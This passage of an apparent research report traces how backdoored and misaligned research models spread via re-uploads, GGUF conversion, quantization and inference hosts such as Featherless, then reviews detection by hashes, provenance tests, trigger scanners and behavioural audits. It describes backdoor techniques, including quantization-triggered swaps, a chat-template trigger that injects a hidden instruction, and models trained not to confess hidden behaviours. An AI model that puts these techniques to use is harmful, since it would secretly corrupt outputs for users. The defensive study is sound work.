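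Attackers usually can't know which quantization method a user will choose. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prepared two translation models to confuse friend and enemy in military messages after 8-bit quantization, then tested them with other methods. The first model swapped 84% of the relevant terms at 8 bits, 46% in NF4, a 4-bit format with an unevenly spaced grid, and only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. The second model's rate fell from 86% at 8 bits to between 5% and 7% in all three 4-bit formats. In two small chat models, a planted political slant disappeared almost entirely when the quantization method changed.

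A different quantization method often disrupts such an attack, but the number of bits doesn't predict whether it will. The models tested had only about a billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run. Li and colleagues report a case that is harder to defend against, in which a malicious adapter behaves normally on a full-precision base but makes wrong decisions once the user quantizes that base. The adapter worked with five quantization methods and with settings it had not been trained on, so choosing an unusual method is not a dependable defence.

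A model organism that leaks by accident is very unlikely to become unsafe only when quantized, just as it is very unlikely to become unsafe only when merged. The danger comes from attackers who expect someone to test the original model and then deploy a quantized copy.

Test results for the full-precision model therefore may not hold for a quantized copy, and results for one quantized copy may not hold for another made with a different method. Quantization may also introduce a fault that the original model lacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed that a tampered quantization program can plant a backdoor in a clean classifier solely through how it rounds values.

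Anyone deploying a quantized model should run behavioural tests on the exact file and settings they will use. Li and colleagues recommend giving the same inputs to the full-precision and quantized versions and looking for errors that appear only after quantization. The full-precision version is also worth keeping for use with backdoor-detection tools. One such tool detected the backdoor in both of Pandey and Ye's full-precision classifiers, but missed it in one of them after 4-bit rounding. The office manager in the invented example tested the right file, but a dozen old emails were too few to reveal much.

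## Copies, file conversions and hosted inference

Deployers often test a different file from the one the researchers uploaded. Someone may have copied the model organism to another account, converted it to GGUF or listed it on an inference host. These steps leave the weights nearly unchanged, but any warning is lost unless each person or program copies it too. Featherless, the host that offers Labonne's contaminated merge, describes two sleeper-agent models as suitable for chatbots and does not mention a backdoor. There is no evidence that any customer has used either model for a chatbot.

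### From the hub page to the user

Anyone can download a public repository and upload its files to another account. A complete copy includes the model card, but the copied card does not change when the researchers correct the original.

Converting a model to GGUF produces a new file containing the rounded weights, the settings for splitting text into tokens, and a chat template, which is a short program that formats conversations for the model. Whoever converts the model usually publishes this file in a new repository with a new model card.

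Ollama and LM Studio download such files to the user's computer. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* are to install Ollama and type one command with the repository's name and the quantization type. Someone who copies that command from a forum can run the model without seeing the model card.

Some programs for running models locally have their own catalogues. LocalAI's lists 461 models, each with a short description. The entry for one merged model names all four of its parents, including an "abliterated" one. Another parent seems to have its own entry, which reads in full, "Trained for roleplay uses."

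A customer of an inference host downloads nothing and may read only the host's description. The table shows what usually happens at each step.

| Step | Usually passed on | Easily lost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload to another account | Weights, chat template, licence tag, and the card if the copier includes it | Original account name, later corrections |
| Conversion to GGUF | Rounded weights, chat template, licence tag, link to the parent | Text of the original card, including any warning |
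| Download to a local program | The GGUF file, with its weights and chat template | Everything on the hub page |
| Listing by an inference host | Weights, often rounded, and a new description | Warning, ancestry, later corrections |

### Volunteer converters

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers of open-weight models typically release full-precision weights and leave the GGUF files to volunteers. In April 2026 the researchers counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models there. In January, Hodgkinson counted 156,838 GGUF models from just over 2,500 accounts, an average of about 60 per account, in *Trust at Inference Time*. These figures don't measure how many people run the files.

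Volunteers can convert this many models only by automating the work. One of the best-known converters is mradermacher, which Hodgkinson describes as a team. The mradermacher files in the Hugging Face repository *Doctor-Chad-GGUF* came from a server called nethype/db1, and a program edited the model card. The page's tags include the misspellings "conversetional" and "qween", which the program presumably copied from the original model.

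The card mradermacher published for another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, lists the licence, the training datasets, the tag "medical" and the original as the base model. Its introduction only links to the original and to other quantized versions. If mradermacher converted a bad-medical-advice model organism in the same way, the new card would probably include the medical tag and a link to the original, but not the text of the warning.

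A link to the parent model helps only if the parent's page has a warning. The card for *ksw1/llama-3-8b-sleeper-agent* on Hugging Face gives the developer, the licence and the base model, and says that the fine-tuning tool Unsloth made training faster, but it has no warning. The page showed 82 downloads over the previous month and listed 30 fine-tunes of the model. At least one of these, also by ksw1, does not have "sleeper-agent" in its name. Its card names its parent correctly, but a reader who followed the link would find only a name that suggests a backdoor. No published test appears to confirm a backdoor in either model.

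### Chat templates

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The chat template adds these markers every time the user sends a message. Developers usually write it in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions, and the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*. In a GGUF file the template is part of the metadata, so a converter can change it without changing the weights.

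Even an innocent change to a model's chat template can affect safety. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work, ChatBug, in which models complied with requests they would normally refuse because the format differed from the one used in training. A template can also contain an instruction that applies to every conversation. This matters for model organisms that misbehave only when instructed to. If the researchers had written that instruction into the template, anyone who downloaded a GGUF file of the model would get it too.

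Fogel and colleagues used templates for a deliberate attack. If $T$ is the original template and $m$ the conversation, the altered template $T'$ produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger phrase, $\pi$ is a hidden instruction, and the plus sign means the template puts $\pi$ before everything else. The change takes fewer than ten lines. In tests on eighteen models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and a similar attack made models include the attacker's web links more than 80% of the time. The team measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. Hugging Face's automated scans did not detect the altered files.

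The weights in these files are clean, so someone who tested the developer's original release would find nothing wrong. However, someone who merely automates file conversions would not introduce this attack by accident.

Hodgkinson searched for such templates on the hub using software from Splunk, the data-analysis company that published his survey. He read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to get the metadata without downloading whole models. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. He compared the template shown on each model's page with the one inside its file, and found differences of style or changes to suit other software, but nothing malicious.

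Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates three months later. Growth can hardly explain such a large gap, so the two surveys probably counted differently. Hodgkinson's result makes it unlikely that poisoned templates were common in January 2026, but he could have missed a rare one. He did not test how any model behaved, so his result provides no evidence about model organisms whose behaviour is in the weights.

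Fogel and colleagues point out that developers could use templates to make models safer. For example, a research group could add an instruction to its organism's template telling the model to disclose in every conversation that it is a research model. Anyone who converted the model without changing the template would then pass on the instruction with the weights. The group would have to check that the organism obeys the instruction, and a host or converter could still replace the template.

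### Tracing Qwen-Coder-Insecure

In February 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues published emergent-misalignment/Qwen-Coder-Insecure, a model they had made from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The repository's file history on Hugging Face shows that its files were themselves copied from another account, longtermrisk, where the model's name ended in a string of random characters.

The weights take up about 66 gigabytes, and the model card is 350 bytes long. The card names the *Emergent Misalignment* paper, the base model and the "insecure" dataset, and ends with "This model is not suited for production workloads." The only clue to the misbehaviour is the phrase "broadly misaligned LLMs" in the paper's subtitle. A reader would not learn from the card that the model may give dangerous medical advice as well as write insecure code.

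Two days after publication, the machine-readable fields on the model's Hugging Face card were empty. The card had no base_model entry, so the hub had no recorded link from the model to Qwen. It also lacked a library tag, which names the software that runs the model, so Hugging Face's own inference service could not deploy it.

The page showed two downloads at that point. By April, the *Emergent Misalignment* organisation's page on Hugging Face showed 563 beside the model, apparently its recent downloads. Some of the people who downloaded it were certainly researchers. One of them, Samyani, ran the eight standard questions many times without seeing a misaligned answer, asked for help, and later got the expected results. If 5% of a model's answers are misaligned, asking it eight questions once each will produce no misaligned answers about two-thirds of the time.

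A third party later archived the model on Hugging Face and kept all three sentences of the card, so the copy included the warning.

The inference host Featherless lists *emergent-misalignment/Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025) in FP8, an 8-bit number format that probably leaves most of the model's behaviour intact. The page explains the research purpose and warns against any use that requires secure and reliable outputs. It also identifies the base model as Unsloth's copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a detail missing from the original card. Featherless may have found it in one of the model's configuration files. The host's customers get a clearer warning and more exact information about the base model than visitors to the original page.

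Featherless' *itea1001/Qwen-Coder-Insecure-e15* (2026) describes a fine-tune of the same base model as "primarily suited for" code generation, code completion and similar tasks, and gives no warning. The name suggests a replication of the insecure-code experiment, but no one seems to have verified how the model behaves. It may be as harmless in conversation as the replication in EleutherAI's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure*. But if itea1001 did train it on insecure code, a host should not recommend it for code generation.

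### How a host comes to recommend a sleeper agent

Featherless can host these models without anyone there choosing them. Under the rules in its *Models & Model Compatibility*, any public Hugging Face model with at least 100 downloads becomes available automatically if it has a model card, full weights in the safetensors format and an architecture that Featherless supports. These requirements don't cover the card's contents or the model's behaviour. Customers can also request models with fewer downloads.

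A popular organism can therefore qualify for hosting on Featherless because researchers have downloaded it. The bad-medical-advice organism by cds-jb had 138 downloads in a month, enough to pass the threshold, but it is an adapter and Featherless requires full weights. Anyone could meet that requirement by merging the adapter into its base model and uploading the result.

Featherless appears to generate its model descriptions automatically from each model's name and card. If so, their content depends on what the model's maker disclosed. Featherless' *yifever/sleeper-agent* (2023) warns against general use and lists "mango pudding" among the phrases that trigger the backdoor. This disclosure is useful because a restaurant's chatbot might well encounter that phrase.

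The cards for Cadenza Labs' two models had most fields still marked "More Information Needed". Featherless based two pages on these cards, *Cadenza-Labs/dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-distilled-lora* (2024) and *Cadenza-Labs/dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-standard-lora* (2024), which list general uses, including summarisation and chatbots. Both pages advise caution in critical applications because the documentation is incomplete. This advice is sensible, but customers would not learn about a backdoor from it. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* treated Cadenza Labs' work as a genuine sleeper agent.

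An uninformative model card can also lead to a wrong guess about what the model's name means. Featherless' *dmanningcoe/dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-attn-only-B* (2026) describes the model as having a "sleeper attention only" modification, as if this were a feature of its architecture. The name more likely means that someone trained a sleeper agent by changing only the attention layers, though this is also unverified. Featherless' *asparius/qwen-coder-insecure-r4* (2026) presents its model as designed for code-related tasks and does not explain "insecure".

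A descriptive name can make up for a poor model card. Several models published in 2026 have "bad medical advice" in their names, and their pages on Featherless all have some warning. Featherless' *longtermrisk/Llama-3.1-8B-bad-medical-advice-sft-seed3* (2026) restricts its model to controlled research. The page describes the model's purpose as what "appears to be" research, which suggests that Featherless inferred this from the name. Featherless charges $0.37 for input and $0.38 for output, presumably per million tokens. It charges the same for dmanningcoe's model, which is the same size, so these are probably standard rates and not a sign that anyone deliberately chose to sell a model that gives bad medical advice.

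The position of a warning matters too. Featherless' *w3en2g/EM_QTA_Qwen3-0.6B_bad_medical_advice_1003_6k* (2026) opens by describing a model fine-tuned to generate responses "related to medical advice". The warning that the model is unsuitable for reliable medical advice appears only in the last line. Featherless' *ssslakter/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct_bad-medical-advice* (2026) puts its caution about health questions in the opening description.

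### The adapter that nobody should serve

The makers of some organisms have tried harder to prevent misuse. On the card of the bad-medical-advice adapter, cds-jb writes, "Do not deploy it, do not serve it to users". According to the card, cds-jb has not republished the training data because Turner, Soligo and colleagues password-protected it to deter scraping. The adapter trained on that data has no such protection. Above the card, Hugging Face displays ready-made code for running the adapter, so visitors see how to load it before they see the warning.

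The inference host FriendliAI also has a page for this adapter, with the measured misalignment rates and training details from cds-jb's card. The page may or may not include the warning. A saved copy starts at the heading just below it, but saving the page may have cut off the top. FriendliAI does keep such a warning on another page, *llama 3.3 70b instruct lora sem pool suffix pr005 nh250*, which describes a backdoored adapter and lists "Any production or deployment use" as out of scope. That page also has a link to rent dedicated servers for the adapter.

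Despite the warning, FriendliAI's page makes it easier to do what the researcher asked people not to do. The customer most likely to go ahead anyway is probably another researcher who lacks the hardware to run a 14-billion-parameter model. The warning is enough for that customer, but users of an application built on the adapter see neither the model card nor the host's page.

### Whether anyone uses the hosted models

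A listing does not prove that anyone has used the model. Featherless marks each model as "warm" or "cold", and most of these research models are cold.

| Model on Featherless | Published | Warning or research purpose in the description | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| yifever/sleeper-agent | June 2023 | Yes, with the trigger | Cold |
| Cadenza Labs, standard | April 2024 | General caution only | Cold |
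| Cadenza Labs, distilled | May 2024 | General caution only | Cold |
| emergent-misalignment/Qwen-Coder-Insecure | February 2025 | Yes | Cold |
| EleutherAI/Qwen-Coder-Insecure | May 2025 | Yes | Warm |
| itea1001/Qwen-Coder-Insecure-e15 | February 2026 | No | Cold |
| ssslakter, bad medical advice | March 2026 | Yes | Warm |
| asparius/qwen-coder-insecure-r4 | April 2026 | Not in the opening summary | Cold |
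| w3en2g, bad medical advice | May 2026 | Yes, at the end | Cold |
| dmanningcoe, sleeper | May 2026 | Not in the opening summary | Warm |
| longtermrisk, bad medical advice | August 2026 | Yes | Cold |

According to Featherless, a warm model is ready for inference. Users can still run cold models, and the company claimed in 2025 that it could start one in under 250 milliseconds on average. A "cold" label therefore suggests only that nobody is using the model at the moment. A warm model may have had a recent request, which could easily have come from a researcher. One of the three warm listings, Featherless' *EleutherAI/Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025), is for the apparently harmless replication.

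Whether a model is warm or cold also affects how customers can reach it. Since June 2025, the pages of compatible models on the hub have shown which inference providers offer them, as Hugging Face (2025) announced when it added Featherless. Featherless registers its warm models there every hour and removes the cold ones. Customers who start from the hub page can read the original model card there, but those who find a cold model in Featherless' own catalogue may see only the host's description.

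Monthly requests to Featherless through Hugging Face grew from 173,000 in September 2025 (Hugging Face, *Featherless Serverless LLM*) to 1,253,227 in May 2026 (Hugging Face, *Featherless AI*). These figures exclude customers who connect to Featherless directly. They also don't show which models people used, though popular models probably account for most of the requests.

Featherless's catalogue has also grown, from 6,700 models in mid-2025 to what the company described in September 2026 as tens of thousands. In 2025 it set a target of serving every public model on Hugging Face by the end of 2026. If it dropped the download threshold to do so, even a model organism that almost nobody had downloaded could appear in the catalogue.

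Featherless also promises never to log prompts or answers. This protects customers' privacy, but it means the company could not check old conversations to see whether a misaligned model had harmed anyone, and would have to rely on customers for evidence.

### Why deleting the original recalls nothing

Deleting a repository stops new downloads from that address but leaves every existing copy in place, including any that an inference host has stored.

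In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxicity. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model. They uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as Android Authority also reported, and a link to several copies appeared in the project's Discord channel. The case shows how quickly copies can spread and that a recall can fail, but it doesn't show that the copies did harm, since Microsoft had not found the model to be dangerous.

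OctoAI, an inference host, put WizardLM 2 8x22B online just before Microsoft withdrew it, according to its post *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to replace the model behind that name whenever a better fine-tune appeared. OctoAI disclosed this in the post, but a customer who had seen only the listing would not have recognised the model in news of the withdrawal. Customers also cannot tell from such a name when the model has changed, so they may rely on tests of an earlier one.

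An announcement that models will disappear can prompt people to copy them. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short period before removal. Users organised on Discord to archive the models and moved them to Hugging Face, where more than 5,000 were online when 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on them. Few people would do this for an obscure model organism, but one person is enough to preserve a copy. One person archived Qwen-Coder-Insecure even though nobody had threatened to delete it.

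Deletion also breaks the links from volunteers' GGUF pages to the original warning. Researchers who want to stop distributing a model organism would do better to remove only the weight files and leave the page and its warning online, so that people who already have a copy can find out what it is.

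## How to check a model of unknown origin

If a model's card is missing or uninformative, a deployer can still examine the file and the model's answers, but no available check can prove that the model is safe. Hashes and ancestry tests can help show where a model came from. Backdoor scanners and behavioural tests each find only certain kinds of fault. For a small firm worried about an accidental leak, the most useful check is probably to sample a few hundred of the model's answers to the questions its users will ask.

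### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. If a deployer's copy of a model has the hash the developer published, the copy is identical to the developer's file. The check takes a few minutes at most and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

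A hash check is only as trustworthy as the source of the published hash. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a hash supplied alongside a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. A digital signature gives better evidence of origin. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed this exact file.

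Neither a matching hash nor a valid signature shows that the original model was sound. Mithril Security could have published a correct hash for PoisonGPT and signed it as EleuterAI. A research group can also sign a model organism, and every exact copy would then pass.

Hashes could still help catch leaks. If someone re-uploads an organism's weight files under a new account and name, the files keep their hashes. A hub could keep a list of these hashes and attach a warning to every exact copy. The list would miss all derivatives, though, because fine-tuning, merging and quantization each produce a file with a new hash. Even converting the weights to another file format changes the hash.

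Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence. Scanning also takes little effort, but it would not detect an altered model such as PoisonGPT.

### Inferring ancestry from a model's answers

If a model's ancestry metadata is missing, a provenance test can help trace its ancestry by comparing it with candidate parents. Someone who has the weights can compare them directly, but a customer of an inference host has only the model's outputs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes hosts that reveal each token's probability from those that return only text.

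Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only text. They send the same $T$ short random prompts to the suspect model $g$ and a candidate parent $f$, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation. They then compute how often the two models produce the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right]$$

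Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so $\mu$ means little by itself. The researchers therefore measure the suspect's agreement with several control models that are not its ancestors. They report a match only if, after correcting for multiple comparisons, the candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 62% of prompts and with each of ten controls on 45%. With 100 prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. The correction requires this probability to be below 0.5% for at least one comparison, so the result does not count as a match. With 1,000 prompts, the same percentages would be overwhelming evidence of a match.

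Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the real matches, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were real. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models with no common ancestor may agree closely because they do the same job. If the controls are all general models, the test could mistake that agreement for a family relationship.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a suspect model has inherited from a candidate parent. The name refers to the study of manuscripts, in which scholars trace inherited variants to infer which text was copied from which. The program starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and discards those that the parent answers correctly, since unrelated models often get these right too. It rotates the answer options and favours questions on which the parent clearly and consistently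 prefers one wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. It then asks the suspect model the best 40 questions.

In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B and its official chat version chose the same option on 39 of the 40 questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. The best earlier methods found 19.4% at the same false-positive rate, but the gap is partly due to prompt formats. When the researchers used plain prompts for every model, the best earlier method found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%. At a 1% false-positive rate, someone who compares a suspect model with 200 unrelated candidates should expect two false matches.

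The related models in the Stemma experiment include fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and distilled students, but the main results combine them, so they don't show how much each transformation weakens the test. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that heavy fine-tuning can change a model's answers until they no longer resemble its parent's. Quantization should mostly change answers to questions on which the model was nearly undecided, and Stemma avoids these questions. A merge of several fine-tunes should still resemble their common base, but it may resemble each fine-tune much less. Neither team tested a provider that deliberately disguises a model.

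### Why the base model is not enough

A deployer needs to know whether the suspect descends from an organism or only from the official release it was built on. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family, so a suspect that matches a Qwen-based organism may be a harmless fine-tune of Qwen. Including the official base as a control would help distinguish these cases, but the accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues report is for controls that are not ancestors of the suspect.

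Someone with the weights could compare task vectors instead. Suppose a merge averages $n$ fine-tunes of the same base, and their task vectors have equal length and are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the merge's task vector and that of any one parent is then

$$\cos(\tau_{\text{merge}},\tau_i)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With four parents, the similarity is 0.5, far above the near-zero value expected for an unrelated model. The comparison could reveal an organism's contribution even when its misbehaviour has disappeared. Quantization would add noise and lower the similarity, and real task vectors overlap somewhat. This is only a calculation, and the comparison works only if the tester already has the right organism.

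### Searching for a hidden trigger

A backdoor scanner can search for a trigger even when the model's origin is unknown. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes one that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, backdoored models often continued with examples from the data that had planted the backdoor, including the trigger.

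The scanner generates 510 such continuations with different sampling settings and collects strings that recur in them. It then places each candidate string $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

A low score suggests that the candidate string is a trigger. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate string. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures uncertainty about the next tokens, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

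Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on ordinary questions. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it flags the model if a candidate makes answers to different questions unusually alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, with these results.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Models scanned | Models flagged |
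|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Hostile message | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hostile message | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Hostile message | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hostile message | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Hostile message | 3 | 3 |
| Two public models by Sara Price | Hostile message | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
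| Various clean models | None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the hostile message, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it ranked fragments of the message above the trigger. In the other two, its list of candidates did not include the trigger.

The two public models are the most relevant to accidental leaks, because other people made and published them. The team trained the remaining 45 backdoored models itself. It scanned all of them as originally trained and did not scan them after fine-tuning or merging, which might erase the memorised examples before removing the backdoor.

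The false-positive rate of zero in the table is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. The clean-model results also cover only the test for similar answers, not the one for insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the last step has to measure a specific change in the model's answers, so a backdoor that made a model subtly dishonest might need a test that nobody has written yet.

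The scanner also works best when the trigger is a fixed string. Part of the string is often enough, and in the Gemma models a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to this trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor did, they could recover triggers based on meaning for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

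None of these methods would find emergent misalignment, because it has no trigger.

### Forensic examination of the weights

Tanveer, also at Microsoft, combines a trigger search with an examination of the weights. If a trusted copy of the original model is available, the program measures how far each row of each weight matrix has moved:

$$d_i=\lVert W_i-W_i^{\text{ref}}\rVert_2,\qquad z_i=\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\sigma_d}$$

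Here $W_i$ is a row in the suspect model and $W_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the same row in the original, and $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. The program flags any row with $z_i$ above 3. In one test, Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. The edited model predicted the same next token as the original at every position in eight ordinary prompts, but one row had a $z_i$ of 226.

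A comparison of this kind can show that someone has changed a model, but not why. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model to have a backdoor and another on harmless data. The largest $z$ was 14.6 for the first and 14.1 for the second, and the program flagged both. Most models on a hub are fine-tunes, so the program would flag many harmless ones.

The program can also work without a trusted original. It tries rare and special tokens as triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the model's output for requests to run programs or download files. Tanveer tested this version on 22 model files.

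| True state | Verdict "backdoored" | Verdict "suspicious" | Verdict "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, 5 files | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, 17 files | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The program labelled every clean file "suspicious", so that verdict is of no use to a deployer. The results for the stronger verdict are much better, but they don't show how the program would perform on unfamiliar models, because Tanveer had refined the rules on these same files and some of the backdoored ones were variants of each other. The program also reserves the stronger verdict for output that resembles a harmful action, such as a request to start a program, so it would be unlikely to give that verdict to a model with a hidden hostile message or a false fact.

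Tanveer also tried a small version of the memorisation test. The model that had learned its backdoor from training data produced the planted phrase in 31 of 39 samples, though never the trigger. A model with a backdoor edited directly into its weights produced neither. The test covered only one model of each kind, but the difference makes sense because direct editing may leave no training examples to memorise.

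### Auditing behaviour

Behavioural auditing means questioning a model to find out what it does wrong. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent for this, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools. The 56 target models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation.

The targets were hard to question because the team had trained them not to confess. Before this training, models that learned their behaviour from example conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts, and those that learned it from invented documents confessed on about 51%. The stronger of two methods for training models not to confess reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

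The agent could make up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50%. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and gave the agent the results.

One of these tools has the target model write the user's side of a conversation, which is similar in principle to how the backdoor scanner works. One target model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When the tool had this model invent user messages, the model wrote some in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent tried these messages and discovered the difference.

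White-box tools, which examine a model's internal activity, helped mainly with the easier targets. Activation oracles did best. They raised the agent's success at finding hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Results on other models were mixed.

Good tools also often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found cases where a tool's output contained clear evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agent did not reach the right conclusion. Agents often used a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. A firm that buys an auditing tool because it performs well in isolation may be disappointed for the same reasons.

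AuditBench has no clean models, so it provides no false-positive rate. An auditor who can make ten guesses may well find something to report about a harmless model too.

Many leaked organisms would be easier to catch than these targets, because their makers did not train them to hide anything. If a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of its answers, the number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one is

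$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, a tester needs 59 answers from a model that gives bad answers 5% of the time, and 299 if the rate is 1%. The subject of the questions matters even more than their number. Catching the narrow bad-medical-advice model organism, for example, would take 78 general questions but only 8 medical ones. Recognising a bad answer may also take an expert.

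### Scanning a whole hub

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when organisms are rare. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are organisms with the kind of backdoor that the February scanner can find. If $\pi$ is the share of organisms, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged models that are real organisms is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

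With a detection rate of 88%, the scanner finds about 9 of the 10 organisms. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, which nobody has measured well.

| False-positive rate | Organisms flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 8.8 | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 8.8 | 500 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 8.8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

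All four rates are compatible with the result on 13 clean models. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a hub would have to scan about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

The 109 flagged models in the second row would still be manageable, because the scanner returns the suspected trigger along with its result, and a reviewer can type that trigger into the model and see what happens. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 18 hours. A hub that held back every model Tanveer's program flagged as suspicious would hold back nearly everything, if the program performed on other clean models as it did on the 17 in the test.

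The same calculation applies when a deployer scans one model from this collection. At a 1% false-positive rate, a flag raises the chance that the model is an organism from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 8,000.

### Who can run which checks

A small firm can compare hashes, look up the model's recorded parents and test the exact quantized file it will use. The office manager in the invented letting-agency example could have asked the model sixty questions about electrical faults, gas and damp in an afternoon, and a qualified electrician could have checked the riskiest answers. He should also have asked the model to answer in the format his software would use, since misalignment can depend on the format. These tests could catch bad advice that the model gives often, but they have almost no chance of finding a rare trigger.

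A firm with an engineer and a suitable graphics card can run Stemma and the February scanner. Stemma is open source, and on a 48-gigabyte card it takes about four and a half minutes to prepare the questions for one candidate parent and 38 seconds to test a suspect. The February scanner needs the model's weights and requires no further training. But the firm would have to interpret any flag itself, and would often lack a clean version of the model for comparison.

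Only a hub or a large host can run these checks on every model and reuse the results. It has the original files, can hash every upload, and can prepare the questions for each candidate parent once and use them in all later comparisons. Testing 10,000 models against 100 candidates would take about 440 days on one GPU, or less than a week on 100 GPUs. Unlike a small deployer, a hub also has enough ordinary models to measure a scanner's false-positive rate properly.

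## How much risk leaked research models add

Leaked model organisms probably add little to the risk that people already take when they use models from a public hub. But nobody can reliably estimate how much they add, because nobody has measured how often people unknowingly deploy such models or how often harm follows. For a single model organism, plausible guesses of the added risk range from about 1 in 67 million to about 1 in 120.

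### Five conditions for harm

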